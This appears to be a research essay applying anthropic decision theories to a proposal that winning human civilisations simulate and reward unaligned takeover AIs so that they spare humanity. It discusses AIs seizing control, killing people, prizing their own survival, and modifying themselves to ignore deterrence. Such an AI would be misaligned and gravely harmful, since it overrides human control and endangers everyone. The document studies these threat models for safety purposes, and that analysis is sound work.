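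Different goals are a bigger problem. If the simulators mistakenly build AIs that want staples, a paperclip maximiser gains nothing when those AIs receive planets, so it has no reason to give up Earth for their sake. Armstrong similarly argues that the decisions of altruistic and selfish agents aren't linked, even if both follow ADT. Agents with partly different goals may also disagree over which of several workable linkings to adopt. They would then have to bargain, and ADT has no rule for dividing the gains. Partly for this reason, Armstrong presents ADT as a practical way to secure certain gains, not as the one ideal decision theory.

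### Whether this only moves the problem

The main objection to UDT and ADT is that they turn a dispute about what to believe into one about what to value. Dai accepts this description in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*, where he writes that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". He gives a version of the Presumptuous Philosopher case in which physicists can spend a dollar on an experiment to decide between the two theories. If they skip it and wrongly assume the theory with more observers, they will build a power plant that explodes and kills someone. A trillion times as many copies of the physicists face this choice if the larger theory is true. If the theories start out equally likely, a policy of skipping the experiment therefore saves a trillion dollars for every person it kills. Dai compares this to asking whether one person should be tortured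 to spare a vast number of others a speck of dust in the eye.

The choice now depends on ethics, and people disagree about that too. One commenter said he cares only about the world he is in, and would pay for the experiment. Armstrong is happy with this kind of result. His selfish philosopher bets on the larger universe only at even odds, while his altruistic one accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one because that many copies would share the winnings. He thinks the second bet is no stranger than any other with a likely small loss and an unlikely but enormous gain.

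Critics reply that probabilities are useful for more than betting. If Beauty looks out of the window, she will find that it is Monday or Tuesday, and it seems reasonable to ask how strongly she should expect each. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Dai that UDT specifies what an agent should do but not what it will see next. Dai asked why this should matter for an AI that knows what to do. He thinks anticipation is an adaptation that helped our ancestors but will become harmful once minds can be copied and merged.

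Dai also explains why people can't simply switch to UDT: many human preferences are about experiences we expect to have. Someone who faces torture in an hour might wonder whether to make as many copies of themselves as possible, none of which would be tortured, so that they have less reason to expect the torture. To apply UDT, they would first have to translate their fear into a preference about what happens in the world, and there is no obvious way to do so. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai concludes that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism does.

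How serious this is for a takeover AI depends on what it wants. A paperclip maximiser's goals don't involve its own experiences, so it can compare policies without deciding what it should expect to see. Dai's reply seems adequate for that AI. The reply is much less convincing for an AI that wants a pleasant future for itself, because such an AI can't rank outcomes until it has decided which future experiences would be its own.

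*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) answers the critics with another argument, that an updateless agent can behave as though it were discovering which anthropic assumption is true. Suppose an event with odds of 1 to N would leave N² copies of you. Under SIA, the odds are N to 1 that you will find you have been copied, and under SSA they are N to 1 that you won't. You choose which outcome, the event happening or not happening, will give each copy a dollar. Everyone then remembers the result and plays again.

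Suppose an updateless agent gives each final copy a weight halfway between its SSA and SIA weights. A copy that remembers being copied in five rounds out of eight bets on being copied in the next, because its choice mostly affects later copies that SIA weights heavily. Copies with the opposite memories bet the other way. Each group acts as if experience had taught it which assumption was correct, although an outsider would see no fact that either group had learned. A takeover AI could do the same only if it already had a history of such rounds, and it would still need an initial way to weight its copies.

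## Where different credences lead to the same choice

An AI that follows ADT and wants as many planets as possible, whichever of its copies gets them, spares humanity if pNr > (1 − p)c. An AI that follows SIA and CDT applies the same test in the separate-worlds case, but derives it from its 91 per cent credence that it is simulated. The number of simulations, N, multiplies the reward once in both calculations, because it raises the AI's credence that it will receive a reward under SIA and the total that the policy earns under ADT.

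Armstrong points out that choosing between SSA and SIA doesn't settle what Sleeping Beauty should do, because CDT and EDT disagree about whether the matching decisions of her copies should count. He adds that someone who uses SSA and EDT generally acts like someone who uses SIA and CDT, so an onlooker couldn't tell her credences or her decision theory from her behaviour.

### Four combinations

The calculations below, which are not results from the literature, apply the two-world model to show how far this holds for a takeover AI. They assume the separate-worlds case, identical copies, the narrowest reference class for SSA, and an AI that values planets in proportion to their number.

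Under CDT, the AI considers only the effects of its own act. If it spares humanity, it gains r if it is simulated and loses c if it is real. SSA gives these possibilities probabilities of p and 1 − p, so the AI spares humanity if pr > (1 − p)c. SIA gives them odds of pN to 1 − p, so the AI spares humanity if pNr > (1 − p)c.

Under EDT, the AI's decision to spare humanity is evidence that all its copies do the same. The win world has N copies, which together gain Nr, and the loss world has only one, which loses c. With SSA's probabilities, the AI therefore spares humanity if pNr > (1 − p)c. With SIA's, the win world already has a weight of pN, which is then multiplied by the gain of Nr, so the condition becomes pN²r > (1 − p)c.

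| | Test for sparing humanity | In the example | Choice | Break-even reward per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA with CDT | pr > (1 − p)c | 0.1 against 0.99 | refuses | 99 planets |
| SIA with CDT | pNr > (1 − p)c | 100 against 0.99 | spares | 0.099 planets |
| SSA with EDT | pNr > (1 − p)c | 100 against 0.99 | spares | 0.099 planets |
| SIA with EDT | pN²r > (1 − p)c | 100,000 against 0.99 | spares | 0.000099 planets |
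| ADT | pNr > (1 − p)c | 100 against 0.99 | spares | 0.099 planets |

Only the AI that combines SSA with CDT refuses to spare humanity. The AI that combines SSA with EDT is also 99 per cent sure that it is real, so it thinks it will probably give up a planet for nothing. It spares humanity anyway because, in the unlikely case that humans won, its choice is correlated with a gain of ten thousand planets. The AI that combines SIA with CDT thinks it will probably receive a reward, but only ten planets. These last two AIs hold opposite beliefs about whether they are simulated, yet they would make the same choice on any offer from the simulators.

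The combinations also differ in how they respond when the simulators divide a fixed payment among more copies. Suppose the winners set aside 50 planets in total. ADT and the two combinations that match it refuse however many simulations there are, because they need a total of more than 99. SIA with EDT accepts if there are at least two simulations, since each extra copy raises its credence in the win world without reducing the total that EDT counts. SSA with CDT needs a larger total as copies are added, because each copy's share shrinks while its credence in the win world stays at 1 per cent.

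### Counting the simulations twice

Combining SIA with EDT gives an odd result when the reward is very small. Suppose the winners offer each of the thousand simulated AIs a thousandth of a planet, or one planet in total. From the prior standpoint, a policy of sparing humanity has a 1 per cent chance of gaining a planet and a 99 per cent chance of losing one, so it loses 0.98 planets on average.

A follower of SSA and EDT makes this calculation and refuses. A follower of SIA and CDT thinks it is probably simulated, but it would gain only a thousandth of a planet if it is, so it also refuses. A follower of SIA and EDT has a 91 per cent credence in the win world and counts the whole planet that the copies would gain there. It expects to gain 0.91 planets and lose 0.09, so it accepts.

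The AI has counted the win world's thousand copies twice. They make that world a thousand times more likely relative to the loss world under SIA, and they make the AI's decision there a thousand times more important under EDT. Each step could be reasonable alone, but together they multiply a single reward by a million.

In the one-world case, the double counting disappears and all four combinations agree with ADT. Suppose that reality contains M civilisations, of which a known share p win. There are pMN simulated takeover AIs and (1 − p)M real ones. SSA and SIA give the same credence here, so under CDT either leads to the test pNr > (1 − p)c. Under EDT, the AI's decision goes along with the decisions of all these copies, and the total effect of sparing humanity is

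M × (pNr − (1 − p)c).

This total is the same whichever copy the AI is, so the AI can decide without using its credence that it is simulated. If the reward is ten planets, the AIs across a hundred civilisations gain ten thousand planets in total and lose 99, so the AI spares humanity under every combination. If the reward is a thousandth of a planet, they gain one planet and lose 99, so the AI refuses to spare humanity under every combination. SIA can't raise the probability of the world with more copies, because there is only one world.

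Even in a large universe, the AI can still double count if it is unsure about something that is the same everywhere. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) discusses an example from Paul Christiano. In it, you are 50 per cent confident in a mathematical statement, and a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time outputs "true". It seems obvious that you should now bet as though you were 99 per cent sure.

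But suppose that many copies of you across a large universe check the same statement, and that you care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99 of every 100 copies see the answer "true", and if it is false, only one does. You update on your calculator's answer and reach odds of 99 to 1. If you then use EDT, you count 99 times as many winning bets if the statement is true as losing bets if it is false, so you are willing to bet at odds of 9,801 to 1. SSA has the same problem if your reference class includes everyone with a calculator. With the narrowest class, your credence stays at 50 per cent, because somebody sees "true" either way, but counting copies with EDT brings your betting odds to 99 to 1. In the red jackets example, the narrowest class seemed unable to learn from evidence. Someone who uses that class, follows EDT and cares about all their copies still bets as if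 they had learned from it.

A takeover AI in a universe where every civilisation uses the same training method also compares two possible worlds. The test for each combination is the same as in the table.

### Beauty's bets

The combinations in the table that lead to different choices from ADT are also the ones that lose money in the Sleeping Beauty case. The Dutch book described earlier, which cost Beauty 25p however the coin landed, works if she follows SSA and CDT but not if she follows SSA and EDT. With SSA and EDT, she sees at each waking that accepting would gain her 50p after heads but lose her £1 after tails, when she would accept twice. She gives heads and tails a credence of one half each, so she refuses.

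Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, constructs a Dutch book for the opposite combination, SIA with EDT. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins her $15 if the coin lands heads and loses her $15 if it lands tails. At each waking, the bookie offers her a bet that loses her $20 after heads and wins her $5 after tails. The bookie adds a few cents in her favor to each bet. When Beauty wakes, she gives tails a credence of two thirds and expects to win $5 twice if the coin landed tails. Two thirds of $10 equals one third of $20, so the extra cents make the bet worth accepting. After heads she has won $15 and lost $20, and after tails she has lost $15 and won $10, so apart from the added cents she is $5 worse off either way.

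Briggs also proves that the other two combinations are safe from Dutch books, given some assumptions. Let P(W) be the ordinary probability of a world, N(W) the number of Beauty's wakings in it and X(W) what she gains from one bet there. Both a follower of SIA and CDT and a follower of SSA and EDT accept a bet only if the sum of

P(W) × N(W) × X(W)

over all the worlds is positive. In the first case, N(W) enters through the credence, and in the second through the payoff. To show that this rule is safe, Briggs compares Beauty with an imaginary person who bets once in each world, at stakes scaled up for the expected number of wakings. Anyone who could trap Beauty in a sure loss could trap this person too, and an ordinary bettor with coherent probabilities can't be trapped in this way.

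Briggs concludes that Beauty's credence should be one third if she follows CDT and one half if she follows EDT. Armstrong's objection to Dutch books applies here too, so the proof supports the agreement in the table only for an AI that adds up what all its copies gain.

### Copies that are alike but not identical

Briggs's proof also assumes that Beauty has the same information each time she wakes. Conitzer (2015) shows in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that the agreement can break down without that assumption. He describes the two routes to Briggs's rule from the standpoint of someone who follows SIA and CDT, for whom EDT wrongly counts an act's effects once for every waking, SSA wrongly fails to favour worlds with more wakings, and the two mistakes cancel out. They cancel exactly only if the wakings at which Beauty expects to decide alike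 are the same ones she can't tell apart.

In Conitzer's example, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember waking before. Monday's room is white or black, depending on a coin toss. Tuesday's room is either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's, depending on a second toss. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

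If Beauty wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain, and the second coin chose the opposite colour in two of them. Followers of SSA and SIA should agree on this, because each possibility contains one white room and two wakings. Under CDT, she expects the second bet to return 22, so she refuses to pay 24 for it. Under EDT, she reasons that she would make the same choice in a black room, so if the coin chose the opposite colour, she gains 9 twice, and if it chose grey, she loses 24 once. Two thirds of 18 is more than a third of 24, so she accepts. Together with the first bet, this costs her 2 whatever happens.

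Her calculation is biased because it counts only the black-room bets that win. She would lose money by betting in a black room only if she then woke in a grey one, and being in a white room rules that case out.

A takeover AI could make the same mistake with its serial number. In the earlier example with a thousand numbers, suppose an AI that follows SSA with the narrowest class sees that it is number 417. The win world was certain to contain an AI with this number, but the loss world had only a one in a thousand chance of containing one. The AI's credence in the win world therefore rises from 1 to 91 per cent, as under SIA. If it also follows EDT and expects AIs with other numbers to decide as it does, it counts the choices of all thousand AIs as well. It then accepts the reward of a thousandth of a planet, and would have done so whatever number it saw.

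The AI could avoid this by treating its decision as evidence only about exact duplicates, but Conitzer finds that unappealing. If you see Kim being kind to the person on her left, you become more confident that she would be kind to someone on her right, unless you have reason to think the side matters. Similarly, an AI has no reason to think its serial number affects its decisions. An AI that follows SIA and CDT doesn't face this choice, because its credence was already 91 per cent before it saw its serial number and it never counts the other copies' gains.

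### When the best policy is stable

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study when an agent that acts on self-locating credences will follow the policy that looked best beforehand. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. CDT normally recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

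But the predictor might have made its prediction by simulating you, and you might be the simulation. In that case, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to fill it. If you think you are equally likely to be real or simulated, taking only the closed box is worth $499,500 more in expectation than taking both, even under CDT. The takeover AI's deal works much the same way, except that its simulators run their copies in a different possible world.

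Under CDT, the value of an act can depend on what the agent's other copies do. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask whether a policy is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects all its copies to follow the policy has no reason to depart from it. They restate a result from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that, with exact copies, the policy with the highest prior expected value is always ratifiable for an agent that uses SIA and CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that a policy is ratifiable if and only if no small shift of probability towards any act would raise its prior expected value.

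A bad policy can meet this condition too. Suppose the winners offer ten thousand planets in total, but only if all thousand simulated AIs spare humanity. If a follower of SIA and CDT expects its copies to refuse, it gains nothing by being the only one to spare humanity, so refusing is ratifiable. If it expects them all to spare humanity, its own choice to do so secures the ten thousand planets in the win world, so sparing is also ratifiable. CDT doesn't determine whether it should expect its copies to refuse or to spare humanity.

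A follower of SSA and EDT avoids the bad outcome here. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) describes such an agent as considering a change at every point where it has the same information. The takeover AI can therefore compare all its copies sparing humanity with all of them refusing, and sparing humanity is better, at 100 planets against 0.99. To deter followers of CDT, the winners should reward each copy separately. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer finds that a follower of SIA and CDT always gets the best prior expected payoff when payoffs add up across wakings, as they do in the original deal.

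Cooper and colleagues extend the result to copies that are only roughly accurate. Suppose each simulated AI has an 80 per cent chance of deciding as the real one would, and otherwise chooses at random. The AI can treat the win world as containing an average of 800 true copies instead of 1,000. An AI using SIA and CDT then compares 80 planets with 0.99. The prior standpoint gives the same figures, because a policy of sparing humanity raises each simulated AI's chance of doing so by 80 percentage points.

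The method can approximate much more complicated relations between an agent and its imperfect copies, as long as a small change in the agent's policy never causes a jump in the copies' policies. If such jumps can occur, then in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT agree with the best prior policy.

### Whether double counting is irrational

DiGiovanni defends combining EDT with SIA, or with SSA and a wide reference class, and denies that the losses show a mistake. In Briggs's example, if Beauty can commit on Sunday, under EDT she should take only the first bet, because she has nothing to update on yet and knows that the two bets together lose money. If she hasn't committed, she wakes up believing that tails is more likely and that her other self will choose as she does. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to ignore either belief. Under EDT she should choose the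 best option still open to her, and she can no longer choose from the position she was in on Sunday.

On this view, a takeover AI that heard early on about the reward of a thousandth of a planet, and could bind itself, should bind itself to refuse the offer. An AI that first considered the offer after taking control should accept it, and neither AI would be irrational.

DiGiovanni also objects to Briggs's advice to pair EDT with one credence and CDT with another. Following it would make your beliefs about the world depend on your decision theory, and even on how much you care about your copies. An AI unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT would have to adjust its credence that humans solved alignment to reflect that uncertainty, which seems a strange way to form a belief about a training method.

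SSA with EDT doesn't always match the best prior policy. It can overcount, as in Conitzer's example, but DiGiovanni argues that it can also undercount if agents with the same evidence don't reliably decide alike. In the takeover example, one AI's decision to spare humanity might be only weak evidence about what each of its copies will do. A follower of SSA and EDT would still spare humanity as long as its decision raised the probability that each other copy would do so by at least 0.9 percentage points. A follower of SIA and CDT would spare humanity even if its decision were no evidence about the other copies.

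Those who want consistency over time reply that an agent should care about how its whole pattern of choices turns out. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that an AI, or a team acting as one agent, should judge each act by its effect on expected value as seen from before the game began. The agent then doesn't need beliefs about being in situations that its policy rules out. One commenter on DiGiovanni's essay compares SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one adding red before the blue and the other after. Either recipe works, but someone who follows both adds red twice and doesn't get purple. DiGiovanni answers that SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do, so they aren't two recipes for the same thing. He also rejects the assumption that the goal is the best expected result as judged beforehand.

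Wei Dai raises a different worry in the same discussion. An agent that expects its later self to choose badly by its present standards has a reason to modify itself in advance. Most future agents may then descend from agents that modified themselves, and Dai finds it strange that the correct way to reason would be one that almost nobody used. DiGiovanni replies that, unlike those agents, he isn't bound by a predecessor's choices.

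DiGiovanni's case about belief is stronger than his case about action. Carlsmith has noted that people can bet however they want without changing what they believe. A takeover AI could likewise think it 91 per cent likely that it was simulated and still choose by ADT's test. DiGiovanni would ask why it should, since an AI that has already updated sees only a good bet. The policy of taking that bet loses 0.98 planets on average, but this calculation can't settle the dispute because it assumes the prior standpoint that DiGiovanni rejects.

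The dispute matters to the simulators only if they offer each copy between about a ten-thousandth and a tenth of a planet. If they offer less, a follower of SIA and EDT refuses, as do all the others. If they offer more, both sides recommend sparing humanity, except that a follower of SSA and CDT still refuses anything below 99 planets.

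## Whether deterrence survives without self-locating probabilities

Deterrence survives without self-locating probabilities if the AI wants resources and the simulators reward it with resources in their own world. The promise of that reward then works as a trade, and an AI that chooses by policy has no reason to care how many simulations there are. If the simulators offer no reward and only switch off AIs that misbehave, they can influence only an AI that wants something inside the simulation, such as its own survival. The number of copies still matters for that kind of AI, which must also decide whether to respond to threats at all.

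### One simulation or a thousand

In the example, the winners offer ten planets to each of a thousand simulated AIs, or ten thousand planets in total. Suppose they keep the total the same but divide it among fewer simulations. The table shows what an AI that wants planets, wherever they are, would expect to gain by sparing humanity in the separate-worlds case. The SSA figures use the narrowest reference class.

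| Simulations | Planets for each | Credence under SIA | Gain under SIA and CDT | Gain under SSA and CDT | Gain under ADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.91 | 9.0 | −0.89 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 91 | 9.0 | 99 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Under ADT, the policy of sparing humanity gains the same 99 planets in every row. Under SIA, the AI's credence that it is simulated falls from 91 per cent to 1 per cent, but the AI still spares humanity because each copy's reward grows as the credence falls.

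The number of simulations changes the decision only for the AI that follows SSA and CDT, and for that AI, fewer simulations are better. It needs more than 99 planets for itself, so if the winners divide ten thousand planets among the simulations, it refuses when they run more than 101.

### Whether the simulations do any work

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) relied on a large number of simulations to sway the AI. Soares replied in the comments that neither the simulations nor their number made any difference.

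He imagined that humanity survives in one branch of history out of a billion and runs a trillion simulations there. A takeover AI might then think the odds were a thousand to one that it was simulated. But if it wanted to fill reality with tiny molecular spirals, it would still do better to take the universe in front of it, because the survivors couldn't make up for losing that universe even if they gave the AI everything in their billionth of reality.

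Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the proposal asks the AI to give up one planet, not the universe. Soares agreed that this could make the deal worthwhile, but he still thought the number of simulations was irrelevant. However, Soares's example doesn't show that SIA leads to a bad choice. A trillion copies would have to share at most one universe, so an AI that followed SIA and CDT would also refuse, after comparing a nearly certain trillionth of a universe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a whole one.

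Greenblatt argued that the winners might not need to simulate anyone. If they could predict accurately enough whether a real takeover AI would spare humanity, they could make the reward depend on that prediction, for example by making paperclips for an AI that wanted them. This would avoid creating simulated AIs that might be able to suffer, a possibility that also worried Matolcsi. The winners also wouldn't have to deceive anyone, and they could predict what the AI would do even if it had proof that it was real, a situation no simulation can fully reproduce.

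Replacing the last simulation with a prediction has a much larger effect than reducing a thousand simulations to one. Suppose the winners still offer ten thousand planets but create no copies, so the AI knows that it is real. Under CDT it refuses to spare humanity, because it would give up a planet without causing anyone to reward it. In the separate-worlds case it also refuses under EDT, because it now knows that humans lost and that no winners exist to reward it. Under ADT, the policy of sparing humanity is still worth 99 planets, because the AI continues to count the possible world in which humans won.

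In the one-world case, prediction can deter an AI under EDT too. If 99 of a hundred civilisations lose to takeover AIs, one AI's decision to spare humanity is evidence that the other 98 real AIs do the same, and that the one winning civilisation predicts this and rewards them. Together the AIs give up 99 planets and gain ten thousand. Soares therefore seems to be right about an AI that chooses by policy, but deterring an AI that follows CDT requires at least one simulated copy of it.

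Matolcsi agreed that for an updateless AI, rewarding it with ten planets in each of a million simulations is no better than rewarding it with ten million planets based on a single simulation or prediction. He still wanted to run the million simulations because he doubted that the first AI to take over would reason this way. If it simply considered whether it was probably simulated, a high number would help. The simulations would also probably take few resources compared with the planets, and he wasn't sure that anyone could predict a complex mind accurately without in effect creating it.

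This is a reasonable hedge, but Matolcsi doesn't mention that dividing the planets among so many simulations would fail to persuade any AI that follows SSA and CDT. In the example, a hundred simulations at a hundred planets each would narrowly persuade that AI and give an AI that follows SIA an even chance of being simulated. The winners could avoid the compromise by offering more planets in total, since a thousand simulations at a hundred planets each would persuade both.

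The deal works only if the AI's choice depends on whether the winners would compensate it, and their choice depends on what it does. Greenblatt noted that the AI has to make its largest sacrifices during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be good at predicting a distant civilisation. If the winners know that the AI's choice didn't depend on theirs, they have no reason to compensate it, and the AI may realise this. He thought that a binding promise might solve the problem, because the AI would then have to understand only the promise.

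### A trade between possible worlds

This kind of deal is called acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate with or affect each other each act on a prediction of what the other will do. The humans who win give up planets so that the AI gives up the Earth in the world where humans lose. Soares said the remaining issue is whether the survivors have enough to make the deal worthwhile for the AI.

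The trade is possible because the two sides value different things. In the example, the winners have a 1 per cent chance of handing over ten thousand planets, so they give up a hundred planets in expectation to save one. A civilisation that valued planets only by their number would never agree to this, and it would be no better off even with the smallest total that would satisfy the AI, just over 99 planets. Matolcsi accepts that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, someone who wants as much well-being as possible, wherever it is. It appeals to people who care much more about their friends and families than about one more distant planet.

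Not all of the winners would need to feel this way. Matolcsi calculates that if people alive today divided the reachable universe equally, eighty of them would own a hundred-millionth of it, which is the most he thinks an AI would lose by delaying a year. He adds that more people would have to contribute if success was unlikely. With a 1 per cent chance of success, it would take about eight thousand.

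The winners could also reward partial mercy. Matolcsi would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed during its takeover, but would still give it two if some people survived permanently in freedom. He would also give it two if it scanned everyone's brains before killing them and ran the scans in a virtual world, provided the scans were conscious in the way people are. An AI that follows SSA and CDT would still refuse to leave people alone for ten planets. But it would scan them if it lost less than about a fiftieth of a planet by doing so, because a 1 per cent chance of two planets is worth that much. The AI that follows ADT would leave people alone, because it values that at 99 planets and scanning them at no more than 20.

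A harder problem is that the winners would no longer be in danger when they had to keep their side of the deal. Matolcsi worried that after a million safe years he would think like a total utilitarian and regard the planets as wasted. He wanted to commit himself now, but Wei Dai doubted that anyone could bind themselves so far into the future. A child might solemnly promise to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and the adult would ignore it. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep the promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of the money. Dai replied that this fraction would seem much larger to utilitarians who had a good use for every planet.

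But a promise doesn't have to be very reliable to influence the AI. With ten thousand planets on offer, sparing humanity remains the better policy as long as there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the winners will hand over the planets. Greenblatt thought a promise was needed only under narrow assumptions, because updateless winners would do so without one. Matolcsi eventually made a weaker promise. If he lives to see humanity win, and nobody has found a serious new objection, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it.

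Even winners who want to help might prefer to recreate the Earth in their own universe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this would be much easier and wasn't sure why he should give up resources to save people in another universe. Recreating the Earth would be enough for someone who only wanted humans to exist somewhere, but it wouldn't help the people the AI was about to kill. An AI that expected the winners to do this would have no reason to spare anyone.

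The winners also have to know what the takeover AI would have wanted, since an AI that wants gold obelisks would gain nothing from paperclips. Nobody in the win world has seen that AI, and one commenter suggested that there might be 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to reward individually. Matolcsi proposes choosing a goal at random, with each goal as likely to be chosen as a real takeover AI would have been to have it. If one takeover AI in a thousand would want paperclips, the winners give the reward in paperclips with a probability of one in a thousand. From the prior standpoint, the AI's expected reward and expected loss are both divided by a thousand, so its choice stays the same.

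Soares at first thought that the winners couldn't choose accurately enough. He compared them to someone who knows that the gas in a box was once squeezed into a corner. That person could easily describe a plausible arrangement of the particles now, but almost none of the arrangements they described would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, nearly all of the AIs the winners imagined might be ones that no real history would produce, and the payments would be wasted. Matolcsi answered that a takeover AI would be equally unable to tell a plausible history from a real one, so it couldn't use the difference to rule out being one of the imagined AIs.

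The two men agreed to let judges decide the matter for $100, but while they were still drafting the terms, Soares conceded that his argument about inaccurate guesses was wrong. He did not change his mind about the simulations, and offered a simpler version of the deal to show why. Suppose the winners find a planet where an unaligned AI is about to overthrow the aliens who built it. They could hide, wait to see whether it gives its makers a star, and pay it two stars if it does. Or they could introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give them a second star to live around. The second plan leaves everyone with the same number of stars as the first, without anyone having to pretend that anything is a simulation.

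The example shows that hiding adds nothing when the two sides can meet. It doesn't cover the separate-worlds case, where the winners and the real AI never exist together and can't exchange anything directly.

### Switching off the AIs that refuse

Deterrence fails if the winners pay nothing and only switch off the simulated AIs that harm humans, and the takeover AI values only resources outside the simulation. A simulated AI then gains no planets whatever it does. A real one still loses a planet by sparing humanity. In the example:

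| | The AI is real | The AI is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| It spares humanity | loses 1 planet | gains nothing |
| It does not | loses nothing | gains nothing |

With a 91 per cent credence that it is simulated, the AI expects to lose 0.09 planets by sparing humanity. If the winners ran a million simulations, it would be 99.99 per cent sure that it was simulated, but it would still expect to lose a small fraction of a planet, so it would still have a reason to take the Earth. ADT gives the same answer, because an AI with a policy of sparing humanity loses 0.99 planets on average and gains nothing.

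Nelson's AI could calculate its number inside a simulation, but an AI that wants paperclips in the outside world gains nothing from simulated ones. Soares likewise argues that simulations don't work on AIs that care about the universe beyond their senses. Neither switching off such an AI inside a simulation nor giving it Matolcsi's server would affect anything it wants.

The resources offered to the AI must also come from the world where humans win. Humans who had lost might ask the real AI for half the universe and promise to use part of it to simulate and reward other copies, but they could never offer the AI more than it had just given them. It would do better to keep everything. Matolcsi agrees with Soares that this version of the deal fails.

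### AIs that want to survive

An AI might instead care mainly about its own survival, or about protecting its reward signal. Switching it off would take away what it values most. One more planet would add little to its safety, so Matolcsi thinks the winners could ask such an AI for much more than the Earth.

He would ask it to build a successor that shared humanity's aims and was guaranteed to protect the original AI, and then to hand over power. A simulated AI that did this would be certain to survive. One that merely spared humanity would have a 50 per cent chance, decided by a coin toss, and one that harmed people unnecessarily would have at most a 25 per cent chance.

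The AI's credence matters here. Suppose that a real AI would be sure to survive if it ruled ruthlessly, and that sparing humanity would lower its chance of survival by d. Under CDT, it prefers sparing humanity to ruling ruthlessly if

0.25q > (1 − q)d,

where q is again its credence that it is simulated. With a credence of 1 per cent, it accepts a risk of only about a quarter of a percentage point. It would hand over power instead of ruling ruthlessly only if this lowered its chance of survival in reality by less than about three-quarters of a percentage point. With a credence of 91 per cent, it would hand over power even if it were sure to die afterwards in the real world.

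The winners can make up for running few simulations by offering each simulated AI more planets, but this doesn't work if the AI only wants to survive, because they can't offer it more than survival. Even if a simulated AI were certain to die if ruthless and to survive if merciful, an AI with a 1 per cent credence that it is simulated would accept only about one percentage point of added risk to be merciful. The same limit applies to any AI whose goals are easily satisfied, such as Bostrom's AI that wants forty-five paperclips.

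The number of copies can therefore matter even to an AI that uses no self-locating credence. Suppose an AI follows ADT and wants as many of its copies as possible to survive. With a thousand simulations, a policy of sparing humanity adds 250 survivors in the win world, or 2.5 in expectation, which outweighs any risk to the single real AI. With one simulation, the policy adds only 0.0025 survivors in expectation, and the AI accepts no more risk than the CDT follower with a 1 per cent credence. An AI that cares about the average chance of survival among its copies also accepts only this much risk, however many simulations there are.

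### Offers and threats

Soares objects that an AI that cares about its own experiences should treat this arrangement as a threat and ignore it. He uses "threat" to mean a commitment to make things worse for someone, and to some extent for yourself, in order to change what they do. If the simulators knew in advance that the AI would not respond, they would have no reason to make such a commitment or carry it out. An AI known to give in to threats will attract more of them.

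An updateless AI can consider how its policy affects the simulators' decision to create it. If they would run the simulations only because they expect them to work, a policy of ignoring the simulations means that they never run. An AI that follows CDT can't use this argument once it faces the choice, because it takes the existence of the simulations as given. If it is probably in one, it does better to comply. Soares argued in 2022 that the updateless argument rules out deterrence by anyone who defends the plan by saying it might work. To influence the AI, the simulators would have to be willing to punish it even if they knew that this would achieve nothing.

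Some people might be that stubborn, and if the AI considered only them, it would do better to comply. But Soares expects that other agents would learn to imitate their stubbornness, or even alter their own minds to make the threat sincere. An AI that gave in to every sincere threat could lose most of what it had. Soares acknowledges that his argument depends on a guess about how many such agents there are.

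A LessWrong commenter made a related argument against Nelson's version in 2010. Before looking at the outside world, the AI could modify itself so that it couldn't understand such threats. Nelson's plan relies on humans committing first, but anyone who later simulated the AI would see it make this change before it heard the threat.

According to a reply in the same discussion, the argument also assumes that all AIs would ignore threats from everyone, including people they considered irrational, and that every simulation meant to deter an AI would count as a threat. In practice, an AI might also learn about the plan before it can modify itself, and then it would be too late to commit in ignorance of it. And if an AI that wants planets made itself ignore every proposal about simulations, it would lose 99 planets in expectation in the example, so it should reject only the proposals that leave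 it worse off.

Matolcsi says that his proposal doesn't leave the AI worse off. He never proposes destroying anything the AI values, and he wants it to benefit from being created however it behaves. This answer is convincing for a paperclip maximiser, which would otherwise get nothing from the world in which humans win. Under the scheme it can have ten thousand planets there if it accepts, and it is no worse off if it declines.

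Whether deterrence still works on an AI that wants to survive depends on how the AI counts its copies. In the one-world case, ninety-nine real AIs take over for every civilisation that wins. For simplicity, suppose that all the real AIs survive whatever they do, and that a simulated AI that harms people has a 25 per cent chance of surviving.

| | AIs that exist | AIs that survive | Share that survive |
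|---|---|---|---|
| No simulations | 99 | 99 | 100% |
| Simulations, and all the AIs harm people | 1,099 | 349 | 32% |
| Simulations, and all the AIs spare humanity | 1,099 | 599 | 55% |
| Simulations, and all the AIs hand over power | 1,099 | 1,099 | 100% |

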